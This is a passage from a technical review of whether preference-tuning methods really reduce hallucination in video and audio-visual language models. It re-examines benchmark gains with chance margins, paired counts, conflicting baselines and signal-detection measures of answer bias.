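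The methods in the "same data" comparison with DPO also train on different answers. VDPO and PaMi-VDPO use the reference answers, while the DPO version uses answers that the base model wrote. If DPO does worse, the reason could be the fixed video or the quality of those answers.

Finally, Ding and colleagues compared kinds of alteration on the same test suites used for their main results, which can inflate scores. The effect is probably small, because VideoHallucer scores ranged from 52.6 to 53.8 across six combinations of alterations, and even the lowest is above DPO's 51.2.

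### Generated clips that differ in one action

Shuffled and cropped clips may teach a model to spot low-level artefacts instead of actions, as Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *CounterVid*, argue. They built preference pairs from generated clips that share a scene but contain different actions:

- A program picks one frame from a real clip shorter than ten seconds.
- Claude Sonnet 4 proposes several actions that could plausibly follow from that frame.
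- For each action, an image editor produces a final frame. Claude checks it and can ask for a new edit, up to five attempts in all.
- A video generator fills in about three seconds between the two frames.

For questions about order, Poppi and colleagues join several of these clips in one order and then in another. By design, neither order is more typical, a control that VIDHALLUC's order questions lack.

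The dataset has 26,167 preference pairs, about half on actions and half on order. In 70% of them, the answer stays fixed and the clip changes, as in VDPO. In the other 30%, the reverse is true. The training method, MixDPO, adds the losses from the two types of pairs.

Even the pairs with a fixed clip push the model towards the video. The question is often just "What action is shown?", and the description that is right for one clip serves as the wrong answer for another clip from the same starting frame. These are the reversed pairs that a rule based only on wording can't satisfy. It is therefore worth separating the two kinds of pair, and Poppi and colleagues did so by training a version on the answer pairs alone. Each cell below gives the base model, then that version, then MixDPO:

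| Base model | VideoHallucer | EventHallusion | VIDHALLUC, order questions | VideoHallu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.6 → 53.6 → 54.6 | 59.4 → 64.3 → 64.4 | 78.5 → 80.0 → 80.0 | 35.1 → 36.3 → 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.1 → 55.1 → 55.7 | 70.1 → 72.7 → 72.5 | 82.7 → 87.8 → 90.5 | 38.2 → 39.8 → 39.3 |
| InternVL3-9B | 54.6 → 59.5 → 58.9 | 64.6 → 73.5 → 73.7 | 39.3 → 83.5 → 88.8 | 26.5 → 25.5 → 25.7 |

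VideoHallu tests short answers about synthetic videos. MixDPO beat its base model in eleven of the twelve comparisons. This is encouraging because none of the test suites comes from the pipeline that made the training data. A version fine-tuned on captions of the real clips improved much less consistently, scoring below its base model in four of the twelve.

But most of the gain came from the answer pairs alone. Outside the order questions, those pairs raised the nine scores by an average of 2.8 points, and adding the video pairs raised them by another 0.3. The video pairs helped more on the order questions, adding 2.7 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 5.3 for InternVL3, but they added nothing for the 3B model.

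InternVL3's score on order questions rose from 39.3 to 88.8. A model that always named both actions and guessed their order would score about 50, so learning the answer format can't directly account for the whole gain. But the untuned Qwen models already scored around 80, so InternVL3 may also have been able to recognise the order before tuning and failed to express it as a list. In that case, fixing the format could account for most of the 49.5-point gain.

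Poppi and colleagues' held-out questions offer a partial check, because some need only a yes/no answer about whether a given order matches the video. InternVL3's score on those rose from 53.0 to 84.7. These answers don't require a list, so formatting isn't the problem there. But a base model that strongly favoured one answer could also score near 50, and the gain could then come from tuning that corrected this bias.

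Averaged over all six question types, the held-out scores rose from 36.9 to 45.2 for the smallest model, from 57.8 to 66.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 53.8 to 74.0 for InternVL3. The training and test sets share no starting frames, but they use the same video generators and question formats. These gains are therefore the most likely to reflect fitting to one benchmark. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that leftover artefacts of generation could serve as shortcuts. However, both clips in a pair are synthetic, so the model can't tell right from wrong by detecting whether a clip is real.

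Ten people reviewed 300 of the held-out examples and judged 87.8% of the labels correct, 5.4% wrong, and the rest ambiguous. For pairs with a fixed answer, they checked that the answer fit the preferred clip but not whether it also fit the rejected one. The models mostly kept their general ability. The one clear exception was InternVL3, whose score fell from 76.7 to 69.5 on TempCompass questions that ask for a matching caption.

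Poppi and colleagues also trained their three base models with PaMi-VDPO, with mixed results. VideoHallucer scores rose by 1.0 point for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but fell by 1.9 for the 3B model and 3.9 for InternVL3. EventHallusion scores rose for the 3B model and fell for the other two.

Poppi and colleagues did not replicate the method exactly. They used crops and shuffled frames but no other clips from the same video, and their preferred clips were synthetic. Leaving out the other clips probably isn't the main reason for the poor result, since crops and shuffling still reached 52.6 on VideoHallucer in Ding and colleagues' own experiments. The synthetic clips don't seem to have caused the worst failure either. On held-out order questions with free-form answers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 70.3 to about 42 whether the preferred clips were real or generated. The base models or the training settings may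 matter more. Whatever the cause, the method's original gains don't automatically transfer to a new model.

### Gains from prompting and decoding

A before-and-after score can also include the effects of things other than preferences. In *Exploring Hallucination of Large Multimodal Models in Video Understanding*, Gao, Qu and colleagues (2025) built HAVEN, a benchmark of 6,497 yes/no, multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and used GPT-4o-mini to mark the answers. They then tried to reduce hallucination in LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO-7B, which, as its name suggests, had already been trained with DPO.

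Gao and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on about 5,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning. Another model, QVQ, generated the reasoning for single images, and the researchers repeated each image to make a motionless video. For the preference stage, people deleted or rewrote invented steps in the model's own reasoning, which gave about 3,000 pairs of corrected and original responses. The loss puts extra weight on the corrected passages.

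In HAVEN, accuracy rose from 45.25% to 52.90% after reasoning training and preference tuning. The original model reached 49.56% when prompted to reason step by step, so prompting alone could account for 4.3 of the 7.7 points. The remaining 3.3 points can't be divided between the two training stages, because the main results include no model that went through only one. The reasoning stage used still images as its videos, so it can't have taught the model anything about movement or the order of events. HAVEN is therefore weak evidence about preference tuning on its own, although the two stages together clearly raised the score.

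Scores on these suites can change a lot without any training. Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation*, changed only how the model picks its words. Their method runs the model twice, once normally and once with altered visual tokens that draw less of its attention, then favours words that become less likely in the second run. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score rose from 40.2 to 51.5 on EventHallusion and from 46.5 to 48.0 on VideoHallucer.

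Because the weights stayed the same, the base model must already have computed the information that the better answers relied on. A gain of similar size in a tuned model could also come from information the base model already computed.

### Differences that chance could produce

A benchmark is a sample of the questions one could ask, so a score would shift somewhat with a different sample. For two independent scores near $p$ on $n$ questions, chance alone will keep the difference within

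$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

about 95% of the time. The version of VideoHallucer that Cai and colleagues ran has 976 pairs, which gives 4.4 points for scores near 50%. EventHallusion has 409 yes/no questions, which gives 6.9 points near 50% and 6.5 near 65%.

Ding and colleagues' gain of 5.3 points on VideoHallucer is just outside that range. The gains from ordinary fine-tuning, DPO and VDPO are all inside it, as is PaMi-VDPO's lead of 2.6 points over DPO. Its lead over GPT-4o, which the paper's abstract describes as surpassing that model, is 0.3 points and also inside the range. On EventHallusion's yes/no questions, PaMi-VDPO's gain of 6.6 points is right at the limit, while DPO's gain of 8.6 is outside it.

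Poppi and colleagues' gains on VideoHallucer range from 1.6 to 4.3 points, and each could be due to chance by this standard. Their clearest results are on VIDHALLUC's 600 order questions, where a difference of 3.9 points would meet this standard for scores in the high eighties. MixDPO improves on the base model by more than that for both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3. For InternVL3, it also beats the version trained on answer pairs alone by more than 3.9 points.

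HAVEN is larger, so even Gao and colleagues' 3.3-point gain over prompting is unlikely to be due to chance. If all 6,497 questions are independent, chance could plausibly explain a difference of up to 1.7 points. Many questions are variants of one another, but counting only one in three would still put that limit at 3.0 points.

This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. The two scores are not independent, because both models answer the same questions. Most questions are easy or hard for both, and those tell us nothing about the difference. What matters is how many items the tuned model newly gets right, $g$, and how many it newly gets wrong, $l$. The difference in scores is $(g-l)/n$, and its standard error is approximately

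$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{g+l-\frac{(g-l)^2}{n}}$$

A gain of 5.3 points on 976 pairs means about 52 more correct pairs. If tuning fixed 75 pairs and broke 23, the margin of error would be 2.0 points, and the gain would be far beyond chance. If it fixed 221 and broke 169, the margin would be 4.0 points, which the gain would still exceed. PaMi-VDPO's 2.6-point lead over DPO depends more on the number of changed answers. It would be reliable with about 100 but not with about 390.

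Neither Ding and colleagues nor Poppi and colleagues report these counts, a paired test or error bars. Anyone with the saved answers could run the paired test, usually McNemar's test, in minutes without training anything. The counts would also be useful in themselves, because a method that breaks 169 pairs while fixing 221 behaves quite differently from one that breaks 23.

Even a paired test would not account for variation between training runs. Both papers report a single score for each version of a model, so readers can't tell how much the result would change if training were repeated with a different random seed.

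### Published baselines that disagree

It is tempting to avoid retraining a base model and to copy its score from an earlier paper. The scores for EventHallusion's yes/no questions show how risky this is. All of the models below are untuned:

| Model | Score given by Ding and colleagues | Score in the later version of EventHallusion by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | 47.2 | 36.4 |
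| VideoChat2 | 37.9 | 32.8 |
| LLaMA-VID | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| Video-LLaVA | 50.6 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.2 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4o | 84.1 | 91.9 |

The differences reach 12 points, more than most of the gains from preference tuning. They go in both directions, so no simple correction would fix them.

The number of questions doesn't seem to have changed, since the scores in both columns correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 409. The most likely cause, at least for the open models, is a revision of the benchmark. Between the first and the later version of the EventHallusion paper, the yes/no scores of all eight open models changed only for the clips that mix common and rare events. This suggests Zhang and colleagues revised questions or reference answers in that group, though they don't say so in the later version. Video-ChatGPT's total fell from 193 correct answers to 149. In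 the other two groups, it wrongly answers "yes" to most of the questions whose correct answer is "no", so its drop would make sense if some reference answers had changed from "yes" to "no".

The changes in GPT-4o's scores are harder to explain because they occurred in all three groups. The cause isn't documented, but OpenAI may have updated the model, or Zhang and colleagues may have run it differently.

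Scores for descriptions aren't comparable either. The later version averages them over two groups of clips and leaves out the third, common events with misleading questions. Ding and colleagues' figures are consistent with an average over all three. The later version also appears to contain an error in one total. It lists a yes/no score of 49.1% for ShareGPT4Video, but the model's scores on the three groups imply 36.9%. A researcher who used the listed total as a baseline would set it about 12 points too high.

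"EventHallusion score" can also refer to different quantities. Ding and colleagues take the plain mean of the yes/no and description scores, while Cai and colleagues weight each score by its number of items. If a model scores 70% on the yes/no questions and 40% on the descriptions, the plain mean is 55.0% and the weighted mean is 57.3%. Cai and colleagues also use a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to judge the descriptions.

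VideoHallucer has the same problem on a smaller scale. For untuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Poppi and colleagues report a score of 52.6, while Cai and colleagues report 46.5. The 6.1-point gap is about three times the 2.0 points that the same model gained from MixDPO. Differences in frame sampling, resolution or the handling of answers could all contribute, but the two papers don't give enough detail to tell which did. Measured against the lower baseline, the MixDPO model's gain would appear to be 8.1 points.

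## Before-and-after scores for audio and audio-visual models

A model can often guess the sound in a video from the picture. *Don't Let the Video Speak* (Baid, Xue and Grauman, 2026) gives the example of a model that sees a police car and reports a siren although the car is silent. This is a cross-modal hallucination, which means reporting a sound that isn't there because of the picture, or a sight that isn't there because of the soundtrack. If the siren had been on, the same guess would have been correct, so a model can answer many questions about sound without using the audio.

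Researchers can measure how much video affects a model's answers about sound by giving the model more frames. When Baid and colleagues did this, the model's accuracy on questions about sound fell from 76.8% to 74.0%. A tuned model could recover the lost accuracy by using the sound better, but it could also score higher by confirming fewer sounds overall.

### What the benchmarks ask

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *AVHBench*, took clips from the test portions of two captioned datasets, VALOR and AudioCaps. GPT-4 sorted the objects in each clip by whether they were visible and whether they made a sound, and people checked the results. The benchmark has four tasks:

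- Sound questions (2,290), such as "Is the dog making sound in the audio?" The object is always visible. The answer is yes if it also makes a sound and no if it is silent.
- Sight questions (1,136), such as "Is the dog visible in the video?" Here the object is always audible, but it may be off-screen.
- Matching questions (1,876), which ask whether the sound and the picture belong together.
- Captions (1,106), in which the model describes what it sees and hears.

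Of the 2,136 clips, 1,030 have a soundtrack from another video. Half of the questions in each yes/no task have the answer "yes", and the scoring treats each question separately. Video-LLaMA, an early open model, answered "yes" to every question about sound and was 50.2% accurate. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it catches, was 66.9. A model can therefore get an F1 score in the high sixties by always answering "yes".

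Models may also be able to answer some of the sound questions from the wording alone, because many of the visible but silent objects are things that rarely make noise, such as a screen in one of Kim and colleagues' examples. A model could say no when asked whether a screen is making a sound, and yes when asked about a dog, without using the clip. Kim and colleagues tested models on the sound alone, the picture alone and written captions, but none of these tests measures how accurately a model would answer given only the question.

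CMM (*The Curse of Multi-Modalities*) has about 2,400 yes/no questions on 1,200 clips. Half of its categories test for false associations, which models learn from objects and events that are over-represented in training data or often occur together. The other half test for dominance, where the picture, the sound or the language prior overrides the rest. *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs* (Mi, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates dominance of the picture with a clip that shows a cat while the only sound is a duck quacking, so a model dominated by the picture would report a meow.

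According to *OmniDPO*, each CMM clip comes with one question about something present and one about something absent. Perception accuracy is the share of correct answers to the first kind of question, and hallucination resistance is the share of correct answers to the second. Unlike VideoHallucer, CMM does not require both answers to be right at once, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 100% on perception accuracy and zero on hallucination resistance.

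AHa-Bench tests models that take sound and text but no video. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) used it with AVHBench and an image benchmark, and estimated from a model's internal states which input the model was favouring. On all three benchmarks, hallucinations came with an unusual rise in the estimated preference for the interfering input. None of the four preference-tuning studies below reports a score on AHa-Bench. One uses the similarly named AH benchmark, which is a different test.

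### Noise in the picture or the sound

*OmniDPO* describes 9,141 preference pairs on 1,076 videos from MSR-VTT, another captioned dataset. For the preferred answers, an audio model described the soundtrack in words, and a vision-language model answered from the video and that description. For the rejected answers, the vision-language model had only the video. Two further loss terms keep the preferred answer fixed and compare the intact clip with a copy with noise in the picture or the sound, much as Wang and colleagues did for images.

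The rejected answers come from a model with no access to the sound, so they probably mention sounds less often. A model could then lower the ordinary DPO loss by favouring answers that mention sounds. This makes the control in *OmniDPO*, a version trained only on the text pairs, particularly useful.

The table gives results on AVHBench's sound questions. The published precision and recall figures imply the accuracy on each kind of question.

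| Version | Correct when the answer is "yes" | Correct when the answer is "no" | Accuracy | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, untuned | 98.8 | 36.4 | 67.6 | 1.90 |
| with text-only DPO | 94.0 | 43.4 | 68.7 | 1.39 |
| with OmniDPO | 94.9 | 60.1 | 77.5 | 1.89 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6, untuned | 78.6 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 1.23 |
| with text-only DPO | 78.9 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 1.34 |
| with OmniDPO | 80.7 | 72.7 | 76.7 | 1.47 |

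The last column estimates how well the model tells the two kinds of question apart, whatever its tendency to say "yes". It is the standard measure from signal detection theory,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of "yes" answers when "yes" is right, $F$ is the share of "yes" answers when "no" is right, and $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve. If tuning only makes the model less ready to say "yes", $H$ and $F$ both fall and $d'$ stays the same. The calculation assumes that the model's evidence for "yes" follows normal curves of equal width, so it is only a guide. With 1,145 questions of each kind, chance could produce a difference of roughly 0.2 between two versions.

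For Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy rose by 9.9 points and the separation did not change, so the whole gain on sound questions could come from the model saying "yes" less often. The tuned model is still more useful, since it is much less likely to say that a silent object is making a sound, but these scores aren't evidence that it got better at telling which objects make a sound. MiniCPM-o improved on both kinds of question, which saying "no" more often can't explain. But its gain was only 3.9 points, and text-only DPO achieved about half of that.

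OmniDPO's results look better on the sight questions. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy rose from 74.1% to 84.4% and the separation rose from 1.45 to 2.09, so the tuned model probably got better at using the picture.

When *OmniDPO* tested the noise terms one at a time, the audio term raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on sound questions to 76.7%, while the video term left it at 66.3%. The contrast between clean and noisy sound clearly matters. But the audio term also raised accuracy on sight questions by 6.8 points, possibly because it mainly taught the model to be more careful about answering "yes".

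On CMM, the same model's perception accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.3% and its hallucination resistance from 70.2% to 74.7%. Both scores rose, so answer bias does not fully explain the improvement. Text-only DPO reached 92.8% and 73.3% without the noisy clips, so most of the improvement doesn't seem to need them. In the category where the picture dominates, text-only DPO had the higher hallucination resistance, 66.0% against 63.5%.

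### Using the right input and ignoring the other

In *MoD-DPO*, Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani (2026) wanted answers about sound to depend on the sound and not on the picture. They generated 18,112 preference pairs for 10,854 videos from MSR-VTT, VALOR and AudioCaps, usually replacing the soundtrack with one from another file. Separate models described the picture and the sound. GPT-4o then wrote preferred answers from the relevant description and rejected answers that borrowed false details from the other one. In one example, a dog pants beside a chair and the question is whether the chair is making a sound. The rejected answer describes the dog as "barking on the noisy chair".

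For a question about sound, let $R(v,a)$ be the log of the preferred answer's probability divided by the rejected answer's probability, given picture $v$ and sound $a$. The loss is $-\log\sigma(M)$ with

$$M=\tau R(v,a)-\beta R_{\text{ref}}(v,a)-\beta_{\text{inv}}R(v',a)+\beta_{\text{sens}}R(v,a')$$

Here $v'$ and $a'$ are corrupted versions of the picture and the sound, and $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the frozen reference model. Chaubey and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$, $\beta_{\text{inv}}=0.02$ and $\beta_{\text{sens}}=0.05$, with $\tau=\beta+\beta_{\text{inv}}-\beta_{\text{sens}}=0.07$. For questions about the picture, the two inputs swap roles.

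During each training step, MoD-DPO treats the two terms with corrupted inputs as constants, so they affect only how strongly the model learns from a pair, not what it learns. If the model still prefers the right answer when the sound is corrupted, $M$ is larger and the pair has less influence, while the same preference with the picture corrupted makes $M$ smaller and gives the pair more influence. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the right answer comes from the sound. A fuller version, MoD-DPO++, adds a penalty meant to reduce the influence of the language prior.

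Chaubey and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni on the same preference data with ordinary DPO and with OmniDPO. These are the results on AVHBench's sound questions:

| Version | Correct when the answer is "yes" | Correct when the answer is "no" | Accuracy | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 94.9 | 59.8 | 77.4 | 1.89 |
| DPO | 93.5 | 65.9 | 79.7 | 1.93 |
| OmniDPO | 86.4 | 75.2 | 80.8 | 1.78 |
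| MoD-DPO++ | 93.8 | 73.0 | 83.4 | 2.15 |

MoD-DPO++ is the only version with clearly better separation. It also shifted the model's answers in different directions on different tasks. On sight questions, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 86.4% when the answer was "yes" and fell slightly, from 91.6% to 90.0%, when it was "no". On CMM, perception accuracy and hallucination resistance both rose by almost three points. A general tendency to answer "no" would not produce this pattern. OmniDPO's gain on sound questions came without any improvement in separation, as in the original paper.

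Accuracy could still have risen without better use of the audio. The supplement to *MoD-DPO* gives the form of the training questions as "Is the {object/event} making sound in the audio?", which is almost exactly AVHBench's wording. A model could learn from these questions that chairs and pavements are usually silent. The version trained with ordinary DPO is the best control because it received the same questions and answers. It gained 2.3 points, compared with 6.0 for MoD-DPO++, so familiarity with the questions probably explains less than half of the larger gain.

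The corrupted inputs also had to differ clearly from the originals for tuning to help much. With heavy noise, average accuracy across three AVHBench tasks was 80.4%. With so little noise that the inputs hardly changed, it was 72.7%, barely above the untuned model's 72.1%. If the improvement had come entirely from the preferred and rejected texts, the amount of noise should have mattered much less.

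The absolute scores are harder to interpret because the papers report different scores for the same untuned model, Qwen2.5-Omni. Chaubey and colleagues measured 77.4% on sound questions, almost the same as the tuned model's score in *OmniDPO*. Baid and colleagues measured 66.7%, close to the untuned model's 67.6% in *OmniDPO*. The source of the ten-point difference is unclear, as it is for the conflicting video baselines. The papers also use the same terms for different measures. In *OmniDPO*, precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, whereas in *MoD-DPO* it is the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes".

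### Preference pairs with a swapped soundtrack

Baid and colleagues replaced the noise with real sound from another clip. They started from 5,000 VALOR clips, and GPT-5 split each caption into one sentence about what is visible and one about what is audible. Their method, audio-contrastive preference optimization (ACPO), uses two kinds of pair:

- Attribution pairs. The model gets the picture from clip A, the sound from clip B and a prompt such as "Describe what you hear." The preferred answer is B's sound caption and the rejected answer is A's picture caption.
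- Sensitivity pairs. The caption stays the same, and describes both the picture and the sound of clip A. It should be more probable with A's own soundtrack than with B's.

These kinds made up 60% of the training pairs, and the rest followed *OmniDPO*. The main base model was Video-LLaMA2, and Baid and colleagues trained only the layer that connects its audio encoder to the language model. Because the language model stayed frozen, the tuning could do little to directly change how the model uses text. But the layer could still learn to send a signal that makes "no" more likely, whatever the sound.

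| Version | Correct when the answer is "yes" | Correct when the answer is "no" | Accuracy | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 88.5 | 59.5 | 74.0 | 1.44 |
| Fine-tuning on captions | 83.5 | 68.8 | 76.2 | 1.46 |
| DPO | 88.9 | 63.0 | 76.0 | 1.55 |
| OmniDPO | 81.6 | 75.1 | 78.4 | 1.58 |
| ACPO | 82.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 | 1.68 |

ACPO's accuracy on AVHBench's sound questions is 5.9 points above the base model's. Part of the gain came from answering "no" more often, but the model also got better at distinguishing questions whose correct answer is "yes" from those whose correct answer is "no". ACPO's lead over OmniDPO is small enough to be due to chance.

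On CMM, the largest change was in the category where the picture dominates. Hallucination resistance there rose from 64.5% to 82.0%, while perception accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 80.5%. Accuracy in the audio-language category, which Baid and colleagues describe as testing sound without a picture, stayed at 85.5%. These results suggest that the model became better at keeping the picture from overriding the sound, rather than at recognising sounds.

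The method also improved the accuracy of two other base models, Qwen2.5-Omni (from 66.7% to 69.3%) and video-SALMONN-2 (from 63.2% to 68.8%). But video-SALMONN-2's F1 score rose from 54.0 to 71.6, and on a balanced test, its accuracy and F1 scores together imply that it went from confirming 43% of real sounds to 79%, and from confirming 17% of absent sounds to 41%. By that calculation, the tuned model hallucinated more than twice as many sounds on these questions. Its accuracy still rose because it confirmed many real sounds that the untuned model had missed.

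### What the swaps teach

A model could learn to choose the preferred answer in an attribution pair without listening much to the audio. The preferred answer always describes sounds and the rejected answer always describes sights, so the model could learn only that "Describe what you hear" calls for words like "barks" and "speaks". Baid and colleagues tested attribution pairs that kept the original soundtracks, and these produced the lowest accuracy and F1 score of the attribution variants. Swapping the soundtracks therefore adds something beyond teaching the model which words to use.

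Sensitivity pairs keep the text fixed, as VDPO does for video, so a model can't satisfy them by preferring certain words. But it could learn to lower the caption's probability whenever the sound doesn't fit the picture, which requires some use of the audio but not recognition of the particular sound. When Baid and colleagues trained on sensitivity pairs alone, accuracy on sight questions fell below the base model's.

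The ability to detect mismatched soundtracks would also help on AVHBench, where nearly half of the clips have them. If a clip shows a dog but its sound comes from an unrelated video, the dog is probably silent, so the right answer to a sound question is usually "no." The object in a sight question is probably off-screen for the same reason, so a model with this ability could do well on both tasks. MoD-DPO++, which trained mostly on mismatched clips, also raised accuracy on AVHBench's matching questions from 54.7% to 69.7%, as expected if it had learned to detect mismatches. Separate scores for real and swapped clips would help show whether it did, but the published totals combine them.

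Baid and colleagues report separate captioning scores for 400 AVHBench clips with their original sound and 400 with plausible but wrong soundtracks. The model must describe only the sound. They score the captions with CIDEr, which measures overlap with the wording of a reference caption and gives rarer phrases more weight. With the original soundtracks, ACPO scored 43.6, OmniDPO 33.0 and the untuned model 27.9. With the wrong soundtracks, ACPO scored 30.6, OmniDPO 18.9 and the untuned model 13.1.

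The result on swapped clips is the strongest evidence that ACPO improved the use of sound. To write "a woman speaks and a cat meows" for a video of frogs, a model has to recognize the sounds, because the picture shows the wrong animal and noticing the mismatch wouldn't identify the right one. However, the test uses the same kind of swap as the training data, and the references are short sentences about sounds, much like the captions that ACPO training favored. Some of the gain on both sets may therefore come from a better match in style.

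To separate the effect of the swapped data from that of the preference objective, Baid and colleagues fine-tuned Video-LLaMA2 on captions of swapped clips without any preferences. Accuracy on sound questions stayed at 74.0%, and accuracy on sight questions fell from 77.2% to 64.3%, so exposure to swapped clips is not enough to produce ACPO's gain on yes/no questions. Baid and colleagues don't report this version's captioning scores, which would have shown how much of the CIDEr gain came from style.

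### Similar gains without training

Mi and colleagues took questions that models answered incorrectly when given both picture and sound, removed the input the question was not about, and asked again. The models then answered correctly in 52.9% to 74.4% of cases on CMM and 31.9% to 46.2% on AVHBench, depending on the model and which input was removed. Changing a wrong answer to a yes/no question always makes it right, so these figures alone would overstate how much the models knew.

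CaRe is a better test because it can also make correct answers wrong. It first uses the model to predict, from the question alone, which input is needed. If the answer from that input differs from the answer from both inputs, CaRe shifts the model's internal state towards the single-input answer. For Qwen2.5-Omni, this raised accuracy on AVHBench's sound questions from 67.6% to 80.9%, more than the 77.5% that *OmniDPO* reports from the same starting score. *PACD* (2026), which also leaves the model's weights unchanged, reports relative improvements of up to 27.6% over ordinary decoding across three benchmarks, including AVHBench and CMM.

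As with Cai and colleagues' decoding method for video, these gains depend on information that the untuned model already had. Preference tuning may mainly teach a model which input to rely on. This improves grounding, but AVHBench and CMM's dominance categories make the choice unusually easy because each question names the relevant input. The benchmarks are much less informative about questions that require a model to combine picture and sound.

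### Models that take only sound

The evidence for audio-only models comes mainly from Cosgrove and colleagues, who applied Wang and colleagues' image method to Qwen2-Audio. They used the DCASE questions and the existence part of the AH benchmark, which has 10,800 clips. Each clip mixes three sound events over a background, and the questions ask whether a given event occurs.

Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 83.0% on the AH questions, a bigger gain than any of the audio-visual methods achieved, and from 56.0% to 70.0% on the DCASE test questions. But in both cases the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and the preferred response was the correct answer while the rejected response was an incorrect one. This is close to ordinary supervised training on the test's format, which can produce large gains by itself. For example, fine-tuning on AVHBench's related training set raised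 Video-LLaMA's score on sound questions from 50.2% to 76.6%.

Cosgrove and colleagues didn't include a version with plain fine-tuning. The closest substitute is their comparison of loss terms. The largest drop on the DCASE validation questions, 7.4 points, came from removing the term that only keeps the correct answer's probability from falling. That is about three times the drop from removing the contrast between intact and distorted audio.

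The most successful distortion on the AH questions was playing the audio backwards. A reversed clip contains the same sound events, so the correct answer to "does this event occur?" usually stays correct. Contrasting the original with the reversed clip could therefore have taught the model little about which events were present. This is further evidence that most of the gain probably came from the labelled answers, although a model can also learn to recognise sounds better from those.

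The gains on DCASE were also uneven. Accuracy rose from 62.3% to 80.0% on complex questions, but only from 39.2% to 43.8% on timing questions. Two of the best teams in the DCASE challenge, which also trained on outside data, scored 60.4% and 62.6% on timing. The untuned model's scores on the validation and test questions are identical to one decimal place, so Cosgrove and colleagues may have measured them only once, which makes the size of the gains somewhat uncertain.

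Evidence for preference tuning is much weaker for audio-only models than for video. The main video studies included fine-tuned controls and outside benchmarks, whereas the audio-only results come from one base model and include neither. Cosgrove and colleagues cite AHa-Bench, which would have been an obvious outside test, but did not use it.

Audio-visual models have better evidence, including repeated tests of one method by different groups, which are rare in this field. In its own paper, OmniDPO raised two base models' accuracy on AVHBench's sound questions by 9.9 and 3.9 points. When Chaubey and colleagues used it to train the same two models on their own preference pairs, the gains were 3.4 and 0.9 points. Baid and colleagues got a gain of 4.4 points with Video-LLaMA2. Accuracy rose every time, but the original paper's largest gain was more than twice the largest the other groups found.

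## Yes/no questions and changes in answering habit

Each VideoHallucer pair has a true question, for which the right answer is "yes", and a false one, for which it is "no". A model that has changed only by answering "no" more often will get more false questions right and more true ones wrong. Ding and colleagues published accuracy on both kinds of question for PaMi-VDPO, which trains on altered clips, and for its controls, so readers can estimate how much of each gain comes from a change in answering habit.

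### Four ways to answer a pair

Let $B$ be the percentage of true ("basic") questions a model gets right, $N$ the percentage of false ones, and $O$ the percentage of pairs with both answers right. If every answer is either "yes" or "no", each pair falls into one of four patterns:

- Both right: $O$
- "Yes" to both: $B-O$
- "No" to both: $N-O$
- Both wrong: $100-B-N+O$

The second pattern, for example, covers pairs where the model answered "yes" to both questions, getting the true one right and the false one wrong.

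The last three columns below don't appear in Ding and colleagues' paper. They are calculated from its rounded percentages, which pool five categories of question.

| Version | True questions right | False questions right | Both right | "Yes" to both | "No" to both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, untuned | 84.1 | 60.8 | 48.5 | 35.6 | 12.3 | 3.6 |
| with ordinary fine-tuning | 85.1 | 61.1 | 50.1 | 35.0 | 11.0 | 3.9 |
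| with DPO | 81.9 | 66.2 | 51.2 | 30.7 | 15.0 | 3.1 |
| with VDPO | 75.5 | 67.9 | 51.1 | 24.4 | 16.8 | 7.7 |
| with PaMi-VDPO | 82.8 | 69.9 | 53.8 | 29.0 | 16.1 | 1.1 |
| LongVA, untuned | 83.9 | 58.4 | 46.8 | 37.1 | 11.6 | 4.5 |
| with DPO | 78.5 | 64.3 | 48.1 | 30.4 | 16.2 | 5.3 |
| with PaMi-VDPO | 79.6 | 70.7 | 50.9 | 28.7 | 19.8 | 0.6 |

DPO raised LongVA's accuracy on false questions by 5.9 points, but this overstates the reduction in hallucination. The share of pairs with both answers right rose by only 1.3 points. The other 4.6 points came from an increase in pairs where the model answered "no" to both questions, rejecting a true statement along with the false one. For LLaVA-OneVision, DPO raised accuracy on false questions by 5.4 points, and each kind of pair accounted for 2.7.

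DPO and VDPO have almost the same pair score on LLaVA-OneVision (51.2 and 51.1), but VDPO lost 8.6 points on the true questions and more than doubled the share of pairs with both answers wrong. When asked about things that did happen, the VDPO model would give a wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

PaMi-VDPO looks better on LLaVA-OneVision, where 5.3 of the 9.1 points it gained on false questions came from pairs that the model now gets fully right. With LongVA, however, 8.2 of the 12.3 points came from more pairs answered "no" to both questions. Pairs answered "yes" to both fell by 8.4 points, so the model gave the same answer to both questions about as often as before, but that answer was more often "no". The pair score improved as the share of pairs with both answers wrong fell from 4.5% to 0.6%. These are net changes, since the published scores don't show how the answers to individual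 pairs changed.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory puts the two effects on separate scales. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the separation calculated earlier for AVHBench. The criterion, $c$, is the threshold of evidence above which the model answers "yes", measured from the midpoint between the average evidence on true questions and on false ones. In terms of the two accuracies,

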